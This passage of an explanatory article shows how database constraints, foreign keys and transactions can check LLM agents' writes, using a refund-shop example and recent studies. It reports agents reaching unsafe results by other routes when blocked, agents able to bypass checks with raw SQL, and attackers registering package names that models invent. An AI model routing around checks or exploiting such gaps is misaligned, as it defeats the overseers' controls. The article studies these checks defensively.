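The 100% rate for tickets therefore comes mainly from one field, and many people would consider "frustrated" a reasonable guess. But the database stores that guess in the same form as something the customer said, so later users can't tell them apart.

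The results also depend on the subject. The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format, even though Sonnet invented reactions to the social media posts in 90% of trials with required fields. A shop can't assume that either figure applies to refund emails. PhantomFill is one author's study of synthetic English texts, and the commercial models ran inside their vendors' coding tools, whose hidden instructions may have affected the answers. No one appears to have published a replication or tested newer models.

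*CASCADE* (2026), a paper on a biomedical prediction system, offers a little independent support. It describes three queries that did not make clear which type of perturbation the user meant. Two models received each query, and in all six calls they filled in a specific type. The developers had added a check for an empty field, but it never took effect because the field was never empty, and a NOT NULL constraint would have failed for the same reason.

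### Omissions and inventions

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates two errors when scoring data that models extract from documents. An omission occurs when the document contains a value but the output leaves out the field. A hallucination occurs when the output contains a value but the correct answer is null. The benchmark separates them because a model scored only on hallucinations could avoid errors by leaving every field blank. Losing true information can also have very different consequences from adding false information.

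*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) turns the distinction into two rates. Let P be the set of fields that the model filled in, and T the set of fields that have a value in the correct record:

factual rate = |P ∩ T| / |P|

completeness rate = |P ∩ T| / |T|

Suppose 100 customers request refunds and 80 of them give a reason. An assistant that always enters a reason has a completeness rate of 100% but a factual rate of 80%, because it invented 20 reasons. Suppose the shop then adds an escape value, and the assistant uses it for those 20 customers and for 10 who did give a reason. The factual rate rises to 100%, and the completeness rate falls to 70/80, or 87.5%. Neither rate measures whether the entered reasons are correct, so that needs a separate score.

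Even when null is allowed, a model can fill in fields that should be null more often than it misses values that are present. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) analysed 60 errors that a model made while extracting details from documents about UK research funding. In 47 cases the model gave a value where the correct answer was null, and in only 4 cases it missed a value that was there. The other 9 were wrong values. Of the 47, 17 were correct values for a different field, such as the total budget in place of the maximum award, and 30 were hallucinations. In a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. Their scoring gives credit for a correct null, so a model gains nothing by guessing at a blank field.

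Which of the two errors is worse depends on what happens next. If the refund assistant misses a reason, the shop has to send Ben another email, but if it invents one, the shop may pay $100 that it doesn't owe. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, gives an invented value the lowest rating if the agent sends it to a tool that changes records, even if the call succeeds. The rating is slightly higher if the agent only uses the value in a search that fails harmlessly. In a medical record, though, missing an allergy could be worse than recording one that the patient doesn't have.

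### Whether escape values solve the problem

Usman recommends including an escape value in every required closed list. An escape value takes little effort to add, and it stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers in both tests. It did little for most of the open models, so a team needs to test its own model before relying on this method.

An escape value can also cause omissions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Unrelated words such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, which suggests the models were responding partly to having an extra option. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, adding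 "Unknown" made little difference.

However, some of those abstentions were useful. When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the skipped questions, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They would get about the same score if they could solve a third of the questions and guessed the rest. That accuracy is better than leaving exam questions blank, but a one-in-three chance of getting a payment wrong is a good reason to ask the customer.

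Models may also apply an escape value inconsistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used three wordings of the same prompt to ask two GPT-5.4 models whether hospital notes recorded various facts about a patient. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", where "no" meant that the note explicitly ruled something out. Merging "no" and "not documented" removed most of the disagreement between wordings. The models were fairly consistent about whether a note reported something, but much less so about whether it denied it or didn't mention it. The larger model was no more consistent overall than the smaller one. Murin had no human-checked answers, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy.

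The shop also has to decide how to store the escape value. If it saves "not stated" as an ordinary reason, it recreates Codd's problem with "???", and a search for refunds with any reason other than "damaged" includes refunds for goods that may have been damaged. If it converts the value to NULL, the same search leaves those refunds out. Either way, whoever writes the search has to remember that some reasons are unknown.

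For the refund assistant, the shop adds "not stated" to the list of reasons and keeps the field compulsory. A record with this value triggers an email to the customer instead of a payment. Rejecting the record and asking the model for another would again pressure it to invent a reason. The assistant can now record Ben's request truthfully, but the schema can't force it to. If it writes "damaged" when Ben gave no reason, the record still passes every check and the shop pays him $100.

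## Foreign keys: checking that what an output refers to exists

The shop's schema can list every permitted refund reason but not every order, because the orders table changes with each sale. If the assistant writes order 12, which doesn't exist, the record still matches the schema.

*Referential integrity* is the property that every reference in a database matches a row that exists. Foreign keys enforce it.

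### What the database looks up

Suppose the shop makes order_id in the refunds table a foreign key to the orders table. When a program inserts a refund, the database searches the orders table for the refund's order_id. It stores a refund for order 7, which exists, but raises an error if the refund is for order 12, which doesn't. The search is fast even among millions of orders, because the database keeps an index of primary keys. Changing a refund's order_id triggers the same search for the new number.

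Before deleting an order, the database must check whether any refunds refer to it. If any do, the database follows a rule that the designer chose in advance. RESTRICT blocks the deletion, as SQL does by default. CASCADE deletes the order's refunds too. SET NULL keeps the refunds but replaces their order_id with NULL. All of these options preserve referential integrity, but the shop should choose RESTRICT, because CASCADE would erase the record of a payment and SET NULL would leave a payment that nobody can trace to an order.

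A refund with no order_id passes the foreign key check by default, because the database has nothing to look up. This is convenient for optional references, such as a goodwill payment not tied to an order. A refund always needs an order, so the shop adds NOT NULL to the order_id column.

The foreign key still lets the assistant refund Ben's order 9 to Ana, because order 9 exists. A composite key, which combines several columns, can prevent this. The shop adds a customer column to the refunds table. The shop's mail software, not the model, fills in that column from the account that sent the request. The foreign key then covers order_id and customer together. For Ana's request, the database looks for a row with both order 9 and Ana, finds none, and rejects the record.

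Missing values are more dangerous in a composite key. Under SQL's default rule, a single NULL makes the database skip the whole check, so a refund for order 12 with no customer would pass. To prevent this, the shop has to make both columns required.

Neither key rejects a refund on order 8. That order exists and belongs to Ana, but it was for a book, and the broken lamp was on order 7. The shop could add a product field and check it against the table of each order's contents, which would rule out a lamp on order 8. A record with "book" and order 8 would still pass, because these tables don't record which item Ana's email was about.

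### Limiting a model to stored values

A foreign key rejects a bad reference after the model has written it. Constrained decoding can enforce the same condition during generation by masking tokens that would lead to a key missing from the referenced table.

*Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) does this in BlendSQL, an extension of SQL in which a query can call a language model. A query might select the rows whose city is the model's answer to "What is the U.S. capital?" If the model answers "Washington D.C." and the table contains "Washington DC", the query returns no rows. Some earlier systems called a model a second time to decide whether the two spellings meant the same thing. BlendSQL instead works out from the query what form the answer must take. An answer that will be compared with 40 must be a whole number, and one that will be compared with the city column must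 be one of the distinct values in that column. BlendSQL adds this information to the prompt and masks every other output.

The team tested the method on 1,000 questions that required both a Wikipedia table and article text. Masking was more accurate than describing the required type in the prompt for every combination of models they tried. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, for a 3-billion-parameter model that answered the calls in queries written by a much larger model. The masks also covered numbers and truth values, so the benefit of restricting outputs to stored values alone is unclear.

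The queries themselves had no such protection. About a tenth of them failed to run, and 15 referred to a column or table that the larger model had invented. Glenn and colleagues also tried a grammar for the queries, but it could ensure only that an argument looked like a table name. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn and Samuel, 2026) describes a newer version in which a query's author can also supply the list of permitted values.

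Unlike a list of cities, a catalogue with millions of entries doesn't fit in a prompt. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a common solution, a prefix tree or trie, in which each path spells out one valid identifier token by token. At each step the mask allows only tokens that continue a path from the current point. *LEGIT* (2026) uses a trie for Uber Eats, where a model names each store and menu item with a sequence of five codes. Only about one in ten billion well-formed sequences belongs to a real store or item, so checking the format alone would be almost useless.

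### Packages that do not exist

Generated code often refers to packages, software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist when they wrote the code. An earlier study used the same requests on models from 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate similar to those of the commercial models.

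Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that they invented between 16% and 48% of the packages they recommended. Adding registry entries to the prompt lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of the eight models.

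An invented package name is a security risk because anyone can register it and upload malicious code for the next programmer who follows the same suggestion. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

This undermines an assumption behind foreign keys. Only the shop adds rows to its orders table, so a matching row is good evidence of a real order, but a matching name on PyPI may mean only that an attacker registered it first. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, and an existence check would accept them all. Churilov doesn't count a name as invented if the package already existed, so the two studies measure different things.

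A package that exists can still be useless for the task. For each request, Djire and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with the ten packages whose descriptions were closest to the description the request was based on. Most of the recommended packages existed, but on average only about 15% were among those ten. Similarity between descriptions is a rough measure of usefulness, and some good alternatives were probably outside the ten.

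### Citations that exist and citations that support a claim

A citation can refer to a source that doesn't exist, or to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines the first error, a hallucinated reference, as one for which no authoritative source matches all the essential details, including the title, authors and year. This resembles a composite key, because a real title with the wrong authors fails, just as order 9 fails for Ana.

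An existence check is easy because it takes only one lookup of an identifier in a finite list and no understanding of the source. Even so, many invented references reach publication. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites estimates for 2025 that range from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences.

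Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists. No registry lists the claims each paper supports, so someone has to read both the claim and the source. Large studies use a language model, called a judge, to estimate whether the source supports the claim, and the judge can be wrong.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured both errors in the same set of citations. Three open-weight models with search tools answered unsolved biomedical questions, and a program looked up the 4,863 identifiers they cited. Only 0.7% did not exist. A judge model then read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 15.9% did not support the claim. A second judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. For example, one model reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real paper about eye medicine that never mentions vaccines. In a small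 preliminary check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did, so the true rate may be lower.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in research reports with web links. The researchers gave 130 questions to 14 models, and their software paired each claim with its citation and fetched the page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but a judge found that the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Some claims may have been marked as unsupported unfairly, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source may never have been meant to support.

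The two studies also use different standards for support. Onweller and colleagues' judge rejected any claim that the page contradicted, omitted or left uncertain. Jeong's first judge put partial support in a separate category and found full support for only 37.4% of the real citations. By that stricter standard, the biomedical citations were no better than those in the web reports.

An existence check can also miss a decline in how well sources support the claims that cite them. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links worked at every setting.

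### What an existence check needs

If a registry is incomplete, the check rejects valid references. Python's built-in modules, such as os and math, don't appear on PyPI. Djire and colleagues show that counting them as invented can raise the measured rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov initially used package lists from 2025 and also counted some correct import statements as errors, because a package and the module inside it can have different names. After Churilov corrected these mistakes and checked the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

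The registry also has to be current. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined codes from a standard medical vocabulary. When language models wrote the codes without looking them up, between 18% and 54% were invalid, nearly always because of a wrong check digit, a final digit calculated from the others. A program can detect that error without a registry. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial service, produced no invalid codes, but 3.47% of its outputs were real codes that were no longer active. Detecting those requires an up-to-date list. A foreign key avoids stale copies because the database checks its own live table at each write.

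Identifiers have to be unique and stable. The shop identifies customers by name, so if a second Ana opened an account, the composite key would let either Ana claim a refund on the other's orders. A customer number would prevent this. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) studies a related error, in which models sorting order and shipment records into nested JSON put some under the wrong parent. When the same identifier occurred under several parents, a misplaced record could end up in another valid position. Giving each order, shipment and package a unique identifier sharply reduced these errors but hardly changed the number of exactly correct records. Unique identifiers seem to have made mistakes easier to detect without making the models much more accurate.

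Finally, the check needs a rule for references it can't confirm. Jeong's first attempt treated failed lookups as missing papers and overestimated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. Churilov counted a package as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

Web addresses are harder to check because no complete registry of them exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classified a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, ten mostly older models invented 3% to 13% of their links. Three newer models cut dead links to below 1% when they could use a tool that ran this check. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated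 visits or required payment. In a sample of those, 89% led to real pages.

Rejecting every unconfirmed link would keep out invented sources but also discard many good ones, while accepting them all would let some invented ones through. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) recommends treating unresolved references as high risk and checking them by hand. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) avoids this choice by measuring how much the rate of unmatched references has risen since before language models. This gives an estimate of how common invented references are across the literature, but it can't identify which ones are invented.

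### Whether blocking invented references produces wrong ones

Suppose Ana mistypes her order number, 7, as 12. The assistant gives order 12 a probability of 0.60, order 7 a probability of 0.25 and order 8 a probability of 0.15. Without a mask, the database rejects 60% of the records, and 15% go through with the wrong order. If a mask allows only Ana's own orders, the probability of order 7 rises to 0.625 and that of order 8 to 0.375. Of the records that go through, 62.5% are correct with or without the mask, but the mask raises the share of such requests that lead to a refund on the wrong order from 15% to 37.5%. The shop also no longer gets the error that could have alerted it to the problem.

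*SIDScope* (2026) provides evidence of this from a recommendation system. A model generated 50 candidate identifiers for each of 500 cases, with one correct item per case. Without a mask, 988 of the 25,000 candidates were invalid. With a mask, none were. The mask raised the number of cases in which the correct item appeared among the candidates from 35 to 39, but the share in which it reached the top 20 stayed at 4.2%. Nearly all the invalid identifiers had been replaced by valid identifiers for the wrong items.

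Results for code are more encouraging. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) used a mask to prevent models from inventing endpoints, the addresses at which a web service accepts requests. On synthetic tasks, the share of correct calls roughly tripled, although only to 28%. In *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023) limited models to names that existed in the surrounding project. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 13% and 25% in relative terms, and agreement with the original programmer's code rose by between 3% and 9%. Code can differ from the original and still be right, so the second figure probably understates the benefit. However, in one example from *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026), a mask replaced an invented parameter with real ones and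 the answer was still incorrect.

The difference probably depends on whether the model can identify the right item. A mask corrects a misspelling of the right city, but it forces a guess among real items when the model can't identify the right one. The evidence on citations doesn't settle this, because Rao and colleagues measured whether the corrected links worked, not whether the new pages supported the claims.

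Agents can also find another way to do the wrong thing when they are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes a study of transaction-handling agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. This is only one study, and it covered unsafe actions in general, not only invented references.

The shop therefore leaves order_id unmasked. If the foreign key rejects a record, the system emails the customer to ask which order they mean. It doesn't ask the model for a different number, because the model could guess, just as it could with a mask. Emailing the customer helps only when the model's first answer fails the check. If the assistant writes order 8 first, the database finds a matching row, and the shop refunds Ana $40 for a book that arrived undamaged.

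## Transactions: checking a change before it becomes permanent

The shop also wants a rule that the refunds on an order must not add up to more than the customer paid. The constraints so far can't enforce it because each one checks a single refund record. A program has to add up the earlier refunds before it writes a new one, and another agent may write a refund between those two steps. Databases handle this problem with transactions.

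### Commit, rollback and isolation

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. To record a $60 refund, for example, the shop might insert a row in the refunds table and subtract $60 from its refund budget. If the server crashes between the two writes, the database discards the first one when it restarts. This all-or-nothing property is called atomicity. A transaction ends with either a commit, which makes all its writes permanent, or a rollback, which discards them all.

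An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every permanent state of a system, though it may fail temporarily inside a transaction. Suppose every refund must refer to a payment record and every payment record must refer to a refund. Whichever row the shop inserts first, the other doesn't exist yet. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *SET CONSTRAINTS*, the database checks an immediate constraint at the end of each statement, so it would reject the first row. It checks a deferred constraint only at commit, when both rows are present. PostgreSQL can defer foreign keys, primary keys and UNIQUE constraints, but it always checks NOT NULL and CHECK constraints as soon as a row changes.

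Isolation limits interference between transactions that run at the same time. At the strictest level, called serializable, the committed transactions must have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, point out that programmers can then consider each transaction separately. If every transaction preserves an invariant when it runs alone, any mixture of them preserves it too.

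### Two refunds at the same time

Ben's order 9 cost $100 and included a clock for $60. The clock arrives broken, and Ben reports it by email and again on the shop's website. Two agents pick up the two messages. Each one adds up the earlier refunds on order 9, confirms that a further $60 would keep the total within $100, and inserts a refund:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $0 refunded | |
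| 2 | | reads $0 refunded |
| 3 | inserts a $60 refund | |
| 4 | | inserts a $60 refund |
| 5 | commits | |
| 6 | | commits |

Both agents checked the rule, and both checks passed, but the shop has refunded $120 on a $100 order. If the agents had taken turns, the second would have found $60 already refunded and stopped.

This error is called write skew. PostgreSQL Wiki's *SSI* defines it as two concurrent transactions each deciding what to write by reading data that overlaps with what the other is writing. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* gives a very similar example, in which a set of tasks may total at most eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours of tasks and each add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine.

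Whether the database prevents the double refund depends on its isolation level. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes three levels that behave differently:

| Level | Data that a transaction sees | Refunds on order 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed (the default) | whatever others had committed when each query began | $120 |
| Repeatable Read | a snapshot from the start of the transaction | $120 |
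| Serializable | the same snapshot, with monitoring for conflicts | $60, and an error for one agent |

Repeatable Read stops a transaction from changing a row that another has just changed, but the agents insert two separate rows, so this protection doesn't apply. Rereading the total just before the write doesn't help either, because at this level the transaction still sees its original snapshot.

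At the Serializable level, PostgreSQL tracks which transactions read data that others then changed. Agent 1 read a total that did not include agent 2's refund, so agent 1 must come first in any one-at-a-time order, but by the same reasoning, so must agent 2. No order satisfies both, so the database lets one agent commit and rolls back the other. When that agent tries again, it reads $60 and refuses the refund.

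Such a contradiction can involve a loop of many transactions. Every loop contains two of these read-then-changed dependencies in a row, so PostgreSQL looks for that pattern instead of the whole loop. The check is therefore sound, but it is not permissive, because the pattern can also occur without a loop, and PostgreSQL then rolls back a harmless transaction.

The Serializable level slows ordinary software only slightly. Ports and Grittner measured a slowdown of less than 7% compared with Repeatable Read. On a simulated auction site, the database handled 422 requests per second at the Serializable level, 435 at Repeatable Read, and only 208 with the traditional method, in which a transaction locks everything it reads or writes until it commits. In a test based on order processing, fewer than 0.25% of transactions failed and had to run again.

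Conflicts may be more common with agents, because a language model can spend many seconds between reading the data and writing the result, and a longer transaction overlaps with more of the others. The shop can let the model decide first, then open a short transaction that adds up the refunds again and inserts the row. According to PostgreSQL's manual, to retry a transaction, a program must repeat all of it, including the logic that chose the values, which is why the database doesn't retry automatically. If the model chose the amount after reading that nothing had been refunded, the model is part of that logic and has to run again.

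Also, the Serializable level protects the rule only if every transaction that writes refunds uses it. Ports and Grittner list some alternatives. In one, each agent locks the row for order 9 before it reads the refunds, so the second agent has to wait for the first. This works only if all writers take the same lock. A more reliable option is to turn the rule into a constraint that the database can enforce at any isolation level.

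For the refund rule, the shop can add a refunded column to the orders table, with the constraint CHECK (refunded <= total). It also needs a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a certain kind of write occurs. Each time an agent inserts a refund, the trigger adds the amount to the order's refunded column. Both agents now have to change the same row, so at the default isolation level the database makes the second agent wait until the first commits. It then adds the second agent's $60 to the new value of $60. The result, $120, violates the CHECK, so the database rolls back the second refund.

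The trigger must add to the stored value. If an agent calculated the new total from the value it read earlier and wrote "60", the column would contain $60 after two refunds, and the CHECK would pass.

### Where a constraint should live

The shop could instead put the rule in the program that runs its agents, but the check would then cover only the writes that pass through that program. It may not run if an employee corrects a refund by hand or the shop adds a second program. This approach would also go against Codd's rule that constraints belong in the database's catalog. According to O'Reilly's *Codd's Rules for Relational Database Design*, Codd published that rule in *Computerworld* in October 1985 as one of 12 criteria for a fully relational database.

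Most complex rules nevertheless ended up in application code because of the resources needed to enforce them in the database. Kalumin and Deshpande think this arrangement made sense while application code was long-lived, reviewed, and written by people who understood the rules.

Even then it could be hard to maintain. Grittner worked for the Wisconsin court system, whose database had hundreds of tables and held records such as the status of arrest warrants. More than 20 programmers were writing new queries, and other software generated queries automatically. Ruling out write skew would have meant comparing each transaction with every other that might run at the same time, and repeating the work whenever a query changed. Ports and Grittner describe this as infeasible. The errors were also hard to notice because they corrupted data without any warning.

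Language models add many more writers to a database, often through code that runs once and is discarded. In Kalumin and Deshpande's test of model-written SQL, most responses had no check or failed silently, even when the prompt listed the rules. Only 15 of the 60 responses checked the rule and raised an error if the write would violate it.

Those 15 are the most useful to a caller, but they check and then write, as the two refund agents did. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, this can fail in the same way unless the code also takes suitable locks. One response locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row, which would make all other writers to those tables wait. Others used narrower locks that have no effect on a writer that doesn't use the same ones, and another response to the same task used none. Only one of the 60 responses used the Serializable level with retries.

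This was a small test with two models. Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it, so they identified possible violations rather than actual ones. A model that could run its code and see the errors might do better. Still, one writer without a check is enough to break a rule, however careful the others are, so the check has to be somewhere no writer can avoid. A shared program that handles every write could meet this requirement as well as the database could, and Kalumin and Deshpande accept that alternative.

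### Making complex constraints cheap

A trigger that queries other tables at each write can be slow, and at the default isolation level it can miss a violation for the same reason the agents did. Another common method is a shadow table, an extra table that collects the relevant values so that ordinary constraints can check them. The refunded column is a small version of this. A shadow table gives correct results if every write also updates it, but those updates take time.

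Kalumin and Deshpande propose a *constraint index*, which stores in memory only the information needed for the check. For a limit of five students per advisor, the index holds one count for each advisor. Before a transaction assigns a student, it locks the advisor's entry, confirms that the count is below five, and raises it by one. It then changes the table. If the transaction rolls back, the database restores the old count before releasing the lock.

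The table shows some of their results, in thousands of transactions per second with 256 clients. The middle column gives the faster of two methods based on shadow tables.

| Rule | No check | Shadow tables | Constraint index |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs and emails unique across three tables | 87.7 | 57.8 | 79.6 |
| At most five students per advisor | 49.2 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| Limits on authors per item and items per author | 91.9 | 36.6 | 88.1 |

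With constraint indexes, 12 workloads ran at 79% to 99% of their speed without checks. In the best case, constraint indexes were 2.41 times as fast as shadow tables. These results weaken the argument that enforcing such rules makes a database too slow.

But the prototype does not yet provide the protection that motivated it. It checks only writes that call its own functions, so an agent can bypass it by sending ordinary SQL straight to a table. Kalumin and Deshpande also wrote each index by hand and tested limits on counts but not on sums such as the refund total. The shop therefore uses its refunded column and trigger. It gives the agents permission to insert refunds, but not to edit the orders table or change a refund afterwards.

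### Checking each write that an agent proposes

Many agents can reach a database only through tools that somebody else wrote, and those tools may check very little. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem in simulated airline customer service in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The cancellation tool confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it, even when the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The policy appears only in the model's instructions. When GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, acted as the agent, 78% of the failures left wrong data in the database without any tool reporting an error.

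Reddy and colleagues added four *gates*, small programs that examine a proposed write and the current data before the tool runs. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks any change to the number of passengers. A third checks baggage charges, and the last requires the agent to read a record before changing it. If a gate blocks a write, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

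With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 writes, all of them wrong. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, and those without it succeeded at most once in 16, because the gate relied on the stored booking instead of what the customer said.

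Of the 42 writes the baggage gate blocked, 40 were correct. The gate was as consistent as the cancellation gate, but its rule was badly written. In a related test with five gates, removing any single gate other than the cancellation gate raised the success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points. Differences of that size may be partly due to chance, but they are a good reason to measure each gate separately.

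A block doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right action either. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. Some of the overall gain may come from the explanations that accompany a block, since Reddy and colleagues did not test gates that gave no reason. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the benefit on new tasks could be smaller.

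Gates brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. This fits Codd's argument, because a gate mostly makes up for a missing constraint in the system below it. A gate is also weaker than the constraint it replaces. If it reads the refund total and then allows a separate write, it can approve both of Ben's refunds, unless the read and the write belong to the same protected transaction. The gates in this study also allowed a write whenever they crashed, so they were not strictly sound.

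### Letting an agent work on a branch

Some tasks involve many writes that make sense only together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating an agent's whole task as a transaction, which commits only if the result meets the task's conditions and preserves all invariants. But a task may take an hour, which is too long to keep an ordinary database transaction open.

Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, use branches instead, an idea borrowed from the tools programmers use to manage versions of their code. Their system stores large tables for data analysis. An agent starts with a branch that looks like a full copy of the production data, but the system stores new data only for the tables the agent changes. Everyone else still sees the main version. When the agent finishes, a program called a verifier examines the branch and returns true or false.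 If it returns true, the system merges the whole branch into the main version in one atomic step.

Suppose a program calculates table A and then uses it to calculate table B, but crashes after finishing A. If the program was writing to a branch, other people continue to see the old version of both tables, so they don't combine the new A with the old B. If someone finds an error after the merge, the owner can return the main version to an earlier state.

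To test this, Tagliabue and Greco broke a data-processing program by giving it incompatible software packages, then asked agents to repair it. In a sample run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the error logs, created branches for testing and changed the package versions. Other models, including GPT-5-mini, failed but did not damage the production data. Tagliabue and Greco present this as a demonstration of feasibility and give no success rates. They borrowed from proof-carrying code the idea of accepting untrusted work after it passes a check, but their verifier tests conditions that the data's owner chose instead of checking a mathematical proof.

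The branch keeps unfinished work out of the main version whatever the agent does, but catching finished work that is wrong depends on the verifier. If the verifier checks only that table B has the right columns and no missing values, an agent can merge a table full of wrong numbers.

Branches can also reproduce the refund race on a larger scale. If two agents each add a $60 refund for order 9 on separate branches, a verifier that checks each branch alone finds $60 in refunds on each. To catch the problem, the system has to detect the conflict or rerun the verifier on the combined data before the second merge.

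### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the database but does not undo actions outside it. Suppose the second agent had called the payment service before inserting its refund. The CHECK would still reject the row, but Ben would already have an extra $60, and the refunds table would contain no record of it.

The usual remedy is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. If a travel-booking agent has booked a hotel and then can't get a flight, it cancels the hotel. *POLAR* (2026) traces the method to the "sagas" that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 and lists agent systems that use it. One of them, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the task. If a step fails, it runs these actions in reverse order. A language model writes the recovery logic, so the compensation can be wrong too.

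Even a correct compensating action may not undo every effect of the original. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people may have acted on the booking while it existed. A shop that has refunded too much can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse or may have spent it. A second email can correct the first, but the customer has already read the first.

A system can delay actions of this kind until after the check. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether the system can undo or postpone them. The system carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, until the commit. The agent receives a message that the action is queued and can continue working. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues,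 2026) proposes a similar system that holds external actions until it has checked the whole task.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their method with a real mail and message endpoint. They ran 500 transactions that should have failed, for reasons such as a broken tool, outdated data or a veto from a final check, and counted the messages that got out anyway:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
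|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Holding messages until the commit | 0 |
| Holding messages, but with email labelled as the wrong kind of action | 300 |

The system still delivered all 500 messages from transactions that should have succeeded. Two older methods also let no messages out when the researchers configured them for email, so the benefit comes from holding the message and doesn't require this software.

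The last row of the table shows how much depends on the label. A developer decides which actions count as irreversible, and the system cannot check that decision. The labels therefore belong to the *trusted base*, the parts of a system that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the assumption that every action passes through the system, because an agent with another route to the mail server can send messages unchecked.

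Holding actions back also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. After the commit, the shop has to pay Ben and send an email confirming the payment. If the email goes first and the payment then fails, the email is false. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software built on top of the two services can't rule this out. Both services would have to support a shared procedure in which each first guarantees that it can act and then waits for a final signal, and ordinary mail servers don't support one. The shop can still reduce the harm by paying first and sending the email only after the payment succeeds. If the email fails, the shop can send it later.

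The shop adopts a common design called a transactional outbox. The transaction that inserts a refund also inserts a row in a table of payments to make, so the database keeps either both rows or neither. A separate program reads that table after the commit and calls the payment service. With each request it sends an identifier unique to the refund. If the connection breaks and the program repeats the request, the payment service recognises the identifier and doesn't pay again.

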